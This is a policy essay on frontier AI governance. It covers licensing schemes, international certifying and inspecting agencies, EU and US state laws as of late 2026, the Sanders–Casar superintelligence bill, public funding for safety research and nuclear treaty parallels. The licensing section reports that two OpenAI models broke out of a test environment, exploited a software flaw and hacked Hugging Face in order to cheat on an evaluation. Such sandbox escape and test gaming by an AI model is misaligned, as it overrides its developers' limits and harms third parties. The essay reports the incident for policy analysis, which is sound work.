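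Trager and colleagues would keep foreign officials away from AI companies where possible. Some states are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and states would be tempted to use an AI agency the same way. If only American officials see an American company's code, its secrets are safer, but China then has to trust a regulator that belongs to the government it most suspects.

### Licensing

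In May 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed that developers of the most powerful systems should face checks at three points. Before a large training run, an auditor would examine the developer's safety and security procedures, just as biologists must show that a laboratory can contain dangerous organisms. Before releasing any system above a set level of capability, the developer would need official approval, as a drug company does, and would have to supply evidence that the system posed no "undue risk" to individuals, communities or society and that its benefits outweighed its risks. After release, monitoring would continue throughout the system's lifetime, as it does for the side effects of medicines.

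The developer would carry the burden of proof, which is the most demanding part of the scheme. In many industries a company can sell a product until somebody shows it is harmful, but under FLI's rule a company could not release a model if nobody knew whether it was dangerous.

Drug approval is an imperfect guide to how AI approval would work. A drug company seeks approval for its drug to treat a particular condition, and a trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so officials would have to weigh benefits and harms that nobody had specified.

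Approval before release also does not prevent accidents inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The most relevant of FLI's checks is the audit before training, but it would have helped only if the auditor had looked closely at how the company ran its tests.

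Belfield would introduce licensing gradually. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power stations. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

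At release, a regulator unhappy with the test results could refuse approval, or it could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Evaluators would also test models during training, when a dangerous ability might first appear. Companies that rejected oversight would not be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This sanction would hurt a company that is still growing much more than one that already has its data centres.

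### Certifying countries: the International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues modelled their international design on three existing bodies:

- **Aviation.** The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards, audits how well each state oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies.
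- **Shipping.** The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, audits states in a similar way. Other countries' ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that breaks key standards.
- **Money laundering.** The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examines whether states have the right laws and whether the laws work in practice, which it judges by eleven outcomes. It puts states with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

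None of these bodies can punish anyone directly. They judge a state's regulation, and other states decide how to respond. In 2015, for example, when a Russian airliner crashed after taking off from Sharm el-Sheikh, Britain stopped its flights to and from the airport without waiting for ICAO.

The proposed International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws). To qualify, they would have to adopt the international standards and show that they could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions.

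The standards might require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for each model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the data, hardware and training procedure in advance. It would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and its record of obeying the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind. They would have to account for every advanced chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. This would catch a developer that tried to avoid the other licences, because it would still need a data centre to train its models.

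International rules often go unenforced because the government that imposes a penalty bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Every certified country would then have them in its own law, so politicians would have to act to stop enforcement rather than to start it. They acknowledge that if a major market left the scheme, others might follow.

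A more basic problem with the aviation model is that AI is harder to stop at a border. Aircraft have to land and ships have to dock, but a model's answers arrive over a cable, and a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to help design an imported pump. Trade restrictions also work best against countries that depend on the market more than it depends on them. The United States can exclude a small country's airlines with little harm to itself, but few governments could manage without American AI if they wanted to exclude it over inadequate regulation.

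### Inspecting projects: the International AI Agency

Like the IAEA, Belfield's International AI Agency would set safeguard standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and shared access to the technology. It would harmonise national rules and, unlike the International AI Organization, check companies and data centres itself. Belfield calls the difference a spectrum, though, and Trager and colleagues would let the International AI Organization monitor companies directly for governments that wanted the service, which would help countries that can't afford a specialist regulator.

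The agency Belfield proposed in 2024 would grow out of work that governments had already begun. National institutes would test the next generation of models and agree on common methods, and the regular AI summits would turn those methods into shared safeguards. Monitoring would begin with a check that companies had published the safety documents they had promised. Inspections of data centres would come last and cover only the largest. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield had in mind the 1990s, when the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its secrets.

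This plan depends on cooperation that has since weakened, most obviously when the United States withdrew from joint testing. The International AI Organization would be easier to start, since a few like-minded countries could set it up through their own trade laws. But it would cover only civilian AI, so a government could build a dangerous system in a military laboratory and keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies, and thought military arms control would take longer. Their design suits a treaty meant to make companies careful, but Belfield's is a better starting point for one meant to stop rival governments from building certain AI systems, because its inspectors could check directly. However, Belfield expected China to be left out.

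China's absence points to a difficulty with either design. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want safe air travel and want to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Trager and colleagues saw no comparable agreement on AI, and were unsure whether their proposed organisation should be part of the UN.

### What regulators can do in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers of the Western authorities. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under its AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights,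 as well as harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, require access to them and order companies to correct problems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao 高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office can also restrict a model's access to the European market or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

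Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must tell the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but it doesn't need permission to train or release the model. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for enforcement.

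US states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). New York has already opened its register of large developers, but registration does not mean that the state has approved a developer's models.

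Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, although the audits don't begin until 2028. California may introduce outside checks sooner. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

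Government AI security institutes mainly test models. In 2024, Britain, the United States, eight other countries and the EU agreed to form a network of them. Britain's institute cannot demand access to a model or block its release, so it depends on developers' consent. This may encourage companies to be more open, but a company with something to hide can refuse. The EU's AI Office is unusual among the network's members because it can compel companies to comply and punish those that do not.

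| Job | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois | Britain's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Duties in law | Developers write and publish their own frameworks | No binding standards |
| Testing | Commission can evaluate a model | Left mainly to developers | Its main work, with the developer's consent |
| Licensing | None | None | None |
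| Inspecting | Documents and access to models on demand | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | Only with consent |
| Punishing | Fines and limits on market access | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York | None |

China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. But the assessment is mostly about political content, and it covers public services rather than training. None of these systems would meet the standards that Trager and colleagues sketched, because none licenses frontier training runs, the companies that conduct them and the data centres they use.

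### The Sanders bill

The American state laws could not carry out a treaty by themselves, because the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and their authority ends at their borders. A federal regulator would have the nationwide authority that states lack. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to create one, and they released its text on 23 September.

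The bill would set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing advanced AI and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They would also need a charter from the department. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, officials would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill is closer to FLI's licensing model than any other American bill, and it would give one department most of the five regulatory jobs.

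Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty", a term that their summary doesn't define.

Work on advanced AI would stop until the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that this pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. GPT-4 passed that level in 2023, so the pause would include systems well below today's frontier. A president or Senate that delayed appointments to the department would prolong the pause.

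The definition of superintelligence is much broader than the name suggests, and doesn't require a system to far exceed the best humans at nearly everything. The sponsors' summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In Stan's account of the full text, the system has to beat humans in most domains or tasks. Today's best models already outperform most people at many intellectual tasks, so a court might decide that the ban covers products now on sale.

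Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Almost any capable language model can write a convincing lie, so the department would need a much narrower test of deception to avoid prohibiting most of the industry's products, which Casar says he doesn't want to do.

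Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The bill would direct the department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar said that some critics opposed a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

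### Capture by the largest companies

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. The risk is high in AI because the leading companies know far more about their models than anyone else, and because complicated rules can keep out their competitors. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for more government oversight. They may be sincere, but a licensing system that only their companies could afford would also suit them. Companies also help to design proposals. Two of the twelve people who wrote *International Governance of Civilian AI* worked for Microsoft, though the report doesn't necessarily represent their employers' views.

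Trager and colleagues call capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern. They point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so timber companies can't outvote everyone else. An AI standards body could copy this arrangement fairly easily.

Capture is also a poor argument for leaving things as they are. Under California's law, companies write the safety frameworks they must follow, so a company that promises little can comply easily. Casar's objection to voluntary commitments, that this "is not how this works in any other industry", applies to some extent here too. Companies would at least have to win influence over a public body that set minimum standards, while California's law already lets them choose their own.

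### Too few experts

When the EU's new powers took effect, the unit responsible for them had 36 people, according to Stan. It has to evaluate models from companies that employ thousands. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Gao reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

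A regulator needs fewer staff if developers bear the burden of proof, because examining a safety case takes fewer people than building one. Whistleblowers can also help, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. Belfield suggests that national institutes could specialise. For example, one could study the inner workings of models and another the risk that models could teach people to make biological weapons.

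He also expected the workload to be manageable because each leading company would do only one or two frontier training runs a year. Developers now release new versions much more often. A regulator would have to decide which updates needed a new review, and a small staff would be tempted to accept the developer's word that a change was minor.

### Licensing without proof of safety

Tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Regulators who demanded proof of safety could therefore never approve a powerful model, and licensing would become a ban. If they accepted as proof tests that found no dangerous ability, they would be certifying models as safe when nobody had established that they were.

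FLI's wording avoids the first problem because a developer would have to show the absence of "undue risk", a lower standard than proof of safety. A good safety case would also rely on more than tests. A developer might argue that thieves could not take the weights, that staff would notice misuse and that the company could withdraw the model quickly. A regulator could then approve the model for a small group of users and extend the permission if nothing went wrong. This approach is reasonable for misuse by customers, where early problems are likely to be small, but much less reassuring for a system that might escape human control, because there might be no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

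Approval before training is even more speculative, because the regulator would be judging a forecast. The outcome would then depend largely on the burden of proof. A regulator that had to show danger would allow nearly every training run, while one that required convincing evidence of safety might allow very few. Legislators would have to choose between these standards openly, because better testing won't remove the need to choose any time soon.

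### Small developers

Licensing every model would place an unreasonable burden on universities and start-ups, so Belfield proposes a compute threshold below which developers would not face the same requirements. Above the threshold, he expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what the model costs.

Whether that is true depends on the threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 690,000 hours to perform. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a training run of that size would cost about $1.4 million. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cost $14 million, and one at 10²⁶ would cost $140 million. These sums leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they show that many start-ups could afford a run at the lowest threshold and very few could afford one at the highest. A $500,000 safety case would add over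 a third to the cost of the smallest run and less than half a percent to that of the largest.

New York protects small companies differently, by applying its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold is easy to check and exempts nearly every start-up, but it would also exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing, even if it was training one of the world's most powerful models. A treaty concerned with dangerous models would do better to base its threshold on compute rather than revenue, and to offer smaller developers free testing or help with their safety cases.

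## Public funding for safety research

Licensing is difficult partly because nobody can yet prove that a powerful model is safe. Most proposals therefore ask governments to pay for research into better methods, as FLI's pause letter did in 2023 without naming a sum. The work they have in mind falls into five areas:

- **Alignment** research tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, even in situations unlike its training.
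- **Interpretability** research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, so that developers depend less on trial and error.
- **Evaluation** research develops tests of what a model can do and of how it is inclined to behave.
- **Verification technology**, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips, would let inspectors check that states are keeping a treaty.
- **Security** research protects model weights from thieves.

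*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known list of research priorities. It includes the first three areas, along with defences against AI-enabled attacks and work on bias, but omits verification technology, which a treaty would need more than a company does.

### Why companies and single governments spend too little

Companies pay for some safety research because customers want reliable products. But a company that invents a good safety method bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Companies are therefore likely to neglect research on rare disasters. They are even less likely to pay for chip meters good enough to verify a treaty, because the main buyer would be an agency that doesn't exist.

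Governments face a similar problem with each other. Safety knowledge is a public good: one country can use it without leaving less for the rest, and once it is published nobody can easily be kept from using it. Suppose a research programme costs 10 and gives each of ten states a benefit of 3, whoever pays. A state that paid for it alone would lose 7, so none does, although together they would gain 30 for a cost of 10. The result changes with the number of states that share the bill equally:

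| States paying | Cost to each | Net gain for each payer | Net gain for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | None left |

If four states pay for the programme, it is worthwhile for them, but every state would rather be one of the six that don't pay.

A treaty can change this choice by setting each member's share and requiring payment, a system known as assessed contributions. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have ratified it, each government compares a gain of 2 with a gain of nothing, and joins. Once it is in force, a state that stopped paying would gain 3 instead of 2 if the other nine covered its share by paying 1.11 each, so the treaty needs a penalty worth more than 1. The IAEA funds its regular budget by assessed contributions and takes away the vote of a member that falls about two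 years behind on payments. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website makes research contributions voluntary, which leaves the original problem in place.

The example assumes that governments agree on the programme's benefit. A government that valued it at 0.5 would refuse to pay even 1, and governments do disagree that much about the danger from AI. The example also treats research as all or nothing. In practice a government can fund a little research for its own reasons, so the likely result is too little research rather than none.

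### The demand for a third

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues released their paper on 24 October 2023, a week before the first AI Safety Summit. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on the problems they listed and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to Mukherjee's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (2023).

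Scientists from China, the United States, Britain, Canada and Europe made a similar request after meeting at Ditchley Park in England that month. Their statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), calls AI safety "a global public good". It asks leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work "in at least the same proportion". This asks more of companies than the paper does, because the paper's third also covers ethical use. At a later meeting in the same series, held in Venice in September 2024, participants dropped the fixed share and called instead for international funds for safety and verification research that would grow to a substantial part of world spending on AI research.

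Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang put their names to both of the 2023 requests, so the two are not independent evidence that a third is the right amount. Neither text derives the figure from an estimate of how much a given amount of research would reduce the risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and they describe a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, though it would leave twice as much for everything else. The figure makes most sense as a demand for a large change in priorities.

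A company could also meet a safety spending requirement only on paper, by counting ordinary customer support as safety work or leaving the cost of chips out of its research budget. OpenAI's 2023 pledge shows how much the wording matters. It promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 1% of the total after three years. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in 2024.

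Giving safety researchers more chips leaves fewer for other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. These shares are assumptions, not estimates of how companies divide their compute. In this scenario, taking chips from capability research delays more powerful models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for them. The timetable does not change if the chips come from serving customers instead.

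Compute can be taken from capability research or from customers, and which choice sacrifices less depends on how much customers would gain once the race to build the most powerful model was over. In Gan's baseline, taking it from capability research sacrifices less if customers would then receive less than 63.5% of the developer's compute, and taking it from customers does above that share. The case for taking it from research is also stronger when research already uses most of the chips. Gan finds that at least 73% of compute spending in one leading developer's 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers, and on those accounts the chips should come from research.

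### What governments spend

Britain has one of the clearest budgets. The science department's plans (DSIT, 2025) give the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not specify the period. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million. The money pays for model testing as well as research. In its latest annual report, DSIT says the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models.

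The increase was part of a package of around £600 million. Collins (2026), in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, describes most of it as defence against health and security threats from AI. The package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues would count some of this as resilience, but very little of it helps a developer keep control of its own model.

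The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a research grant programme that the UK government launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the project had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for some 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its other backers include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, so states and companies are already pooling some money without a treaty.

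The American figures are smaller and less certain. For fiscal 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. It allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

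In June, a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate discussion draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Under either measure, Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. The Senate's spending bill for 2027 was still a committee draft in mid-November.

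| Funding | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year | The whole institute, including tests of models |
| UK increase, October 2026 | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards, over an unstated period |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m in total | Research grants, paid partly by companies and foundations |
| NIST, fiscal 2026 | At least $55m | AI research and measurement, much of it not about extreme risks |
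| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Expansion of NIST's AI work through the centre |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | The institute's launch and early operation, from Canada's 2024 budget |

Adding these rows together could count the British institute's contribution to the Alignment Project twice, because that money may also appear in the institute's budget. The EU and China are hard to fit into the table because the EU funds much of its safety research through general research programmes, and some of China's takes place in state-backed laboratories that also develop AI.

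By a rough estimate, Britain would have to spend much more on safety to meet the one-third demand. Its main research funder has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over the four years to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. If the safety spending is the AI Security Institute's £240 million for those years, safety gets 13% of the combined total. Adding all of the new £120 million raises this to 18%. The true share could be higher, because some of the £1.6 billion may go to safety, or lower, because the funder also spends on AI elsewhere in its budget.

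The United States is probably further away. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in federally backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times CAISI's maximum funding for the year. The pledge is for using AI in science, not making it safe, but it shows that the government can find large sums for AI when it wants to.

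Industry has far more resources than any of these programmes. The world had AI chips equivalent to roughly 15 million H100s in early 2026. At an illustrative $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, renting them all for a year would cost about $260 billion. The British institute's £60 million a year (about $80 million) would rent them for less than three hours. The $260 billion includes chips that serve customers, so it is much larger than industry's research budget.

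A fairer comparison is with a single company. If a developer spent $10 billion a year on compute and 73% of that went to uses other than serving paying customers, a third of that 73% would be $2.4 billion, about 30 times the British institute's annual budget. Even a large increase in public funding would therefore matter less than a rule requiring companies to spend a third of their non-customer compute budget on safety research.

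### Grants, institutes and shared laboratories

Governments can start giving grants quickly, and many independent teams can try different ideas, but the grants are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers up to £1 million, slightly less than the cost of a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far below the frontier. Grant holders can study open-weight models or work on theory, but they can't train a frontier model to test a method on it. The project partly makes up for this with computing time from Amazon and Anthropic. It has closed to applications, and AISI doubted that it would run a similar programme in 2026.

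Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also use prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard if anyone makes one. This approach would suit chip meters well, because an inspector can describe what the meter must do and the promise would create a buyer where there is none now. It would work badly for alignment, because nobody can yet write a test that an aligned superintelligence would pass and a deceptive one would fail.

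A government institute can hire permanent staff and negotiate access to unreleased models, which is the best available answer to the objection that companies have all the models and most of the talent. The British institute has access agreements with the major developers, but because these are voluntary, its researchers can't easily pursue questions the companies would rather avoid. Company support creates the same difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's biosecurity programme up to £200 million in free use of their models, twice the public money for its new laboratory.

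A shared laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI safety", would pool money, computers and researchers from several countries. CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, an existing example of assessed contributions. Its founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Particle physicists can accept the publication rule because their discoveries rarely help one country attack another. A laboratory that studied how to break a model's safeguards would often have good reason not to publish, so governments could adopt CERN's funding system more easily than its publication rule.

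*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Member states would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP outside the consortium and have cloud companies enforce the limit. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would stay legal.

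The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly increase their abilities. If not, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Its computers would have no internet connection, and its scientists would work in separate groups, pass background checks and sign secrecy agreements enforceable by prison. *Taking control* (2023) combines the plan with a global compute cap so that the consortium would not have to race competitors.

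The monopoly solves a problem for careful laboratories, which may otherwise have to choose between safety and keeping up with rivals. It also concentrates a great deal of power and risk in one place. A mistake or a successful spy there could do more harm than one at any single company today, and members would have strong reasons to fight over control of the site. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, with its 130,000 workers, as evidence that such a place can keep secrets, but Soviet spies penetrated that project, so the example supports the opposite conclusion at least as well.

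Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that many research groups would probably make faster progress than one, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They also accept that admitting researchers from every member state makes secrets harder to keep, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while few take part in the most sensitive work. They do not address the politics of the ban. A shared laboratory without a monopoly would be much easier to set up, and governments could create one before agreeing on any limit.

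### Research that also makes AI more capable

Some safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, in which the consortium learns to match a larger model's abilities with a smaller, more understandable one, and someone who obtains the method could use it to make the largest models much stronger. They therefore propose vetting findings before sharing them, even with member states.

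In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. In that case, which research the money funds matters a good deal. Gan also notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder than telling training from inference, so an auditor would struggle to enforce a one-third rule on a company that wanted to mislabel its work.

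The objection that safety research can also make models more capable applies to some kinds of research more than others. Chip meters, protection of model weights and tests for dangerous abilities do little to increase a model's capabilities, while new ways of training a model to follow instructions often increase them. Public funders could therefore favour the first group, which companies have less reason to pay for. They would still need to fund some alignment research, because metering chips and protecting weights can't make a model's goals safe.

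More funding for safety research may not produce a solution in time. Bengio and colleagues say they don't know whether technical work can solve the basic problems, and that governments would need extreme measures if safety remained too difficult. In Gan's scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Gan built these numbers from other people's judgements of the risk and assumed that safety research works, so they aren't forecasts. Even the lower figure is a risk that no government would accept from a power station. Research funding is a poor substitute for limits on development, though it could make those limits briefer or easier to check.

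### Sharing safety technology with a rival

The public-good argument depends on states sharing their results. In the example with ten states, a programme that costs 10 is worth 30 only if all ten can use the results. If secrecy limited the results to three states, the total benefit would be 9, less than the programme's cost. But sharing a safety result can reveal how a country's best models work or where they are weak.

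The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the same dilemma in nuclear history. As Hatz describes the 2024 study, Ding compared cases in which the United States did and did not manage to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. He found that the complexity of the technology and trust between the sides mattered most. A government can explain a simple idea in a conversation, but sharing a complex system requires long cooperation between engineers, who may expose sensitive details of their own weapons while explaining how to protect the other side's.

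Permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are the usual example of why a state might help make a rival safer. The United States had an interest in Soviet weapons being locked too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on this case to suggest that the United States might again gain by making a competitor safer. It warns that technical help could also improve Chinese AI, and considers risk-management procedures and incident reports safer to discuss. By Ding's reasoning these are also easier to share, since one country can warn another that a certain kind of test environment failed without giving it access to the model that escaped. Helping to align a particular frontier model would need far more trust, because the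 helpers would have to see how its developers trained it.

Cooperation with China is harder for the United States. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when the two countries began to cooperate, the United States was ahead in every part of the nuclear field and China was a latecomer eager to learn. Exchanges between their weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In AI the gap between the two countries is perhaps half a year, so each could learn more from the other than in the nuclear case, but each would also risk more by sharing what it knows.

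The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, in a dialogue that has continued since 2018. RAND argues that such early contacts matter because later cooperation may depend on them, as it did with the locks. This is a reason to start joint work on AI incident reports and verification methods now, and to wait to share alignment techniques until the two sides have some experience of working together.

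## What states without advanced AI would give up and receive

The United States and China could trade safety techniques because each has something the other wants. Most governments have no frontier AI to offer, and a treaty modelled on the NPT would require them to promise never to build any. They will judge such a treaty partly by what they received for a similar promise about nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear bargain

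For a state without nuclear weapons, the argument for joining the NPT runs as follows:

1. If the state builds a bomb, its neighbours may do the same and leave it no safer, so it gains when they all give up the option together.
2. It can still have nuclear power, medicine and research, because Article IV protects peaceful uses and commits members to help one another with them.
3. Its inferior status will not last for ever, because Article VI commits all members, including the five nuclear powers, to negotiate disarmament.

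A state without nuclear weapons benefits when its neighbours also forgo them, even if the nuclear powers break their promises. This helps to explain why many states stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though they call it unjust.

Members disagree about what Article IV promised. At the treaty's review conference in May 2026, Indonesia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. In its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the movement claimed a sovereign right to "the full national fuel cycle", which includes enriching uranium. It also complained that supplier states restrict exports to developing countries through groups that exclude those countries, and that some IAEA technical cooperation projects have no funding.

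The American lawyer Christopher Ford offered a narrower reading at a debate summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2011). He thought Article IV could plausibly mean a right to the benefits of nuclear technology, but not to any particular technology that inspectors could not adequately safeguard. The wording partly supports both sides. It protects "research, production and use", which seems to cover more than buying electricity, but only "in conformity with Articles I and II", which rule out making a bomb. In practice, developing countries have received real help with medicine, farming and power, but much less with enrichment.

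The disarmament promise has fared worse, although lawyers dispute what it requires. In 1996 the International Court of Justice described Article VI as a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations", according to *The ICJ and nuclear disarmament*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog. Ford (2007) replied in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that the opinion was only advisory, that nobody had asked the court about Article VI, and that the article requires states only to pursue negotiations in good faith.

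The drafting history supports Ford's view that the treaty does not require specific cuts. India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) wanted it to require them but failed to get this. Mexico then proposed the phrase about negotiating in good faith, and the American and Soviet drafters adopted it without the specific goals Mexico had attached. But even on Ford's reading, a nuclear power that refuses to negotiate breaks the treaty.

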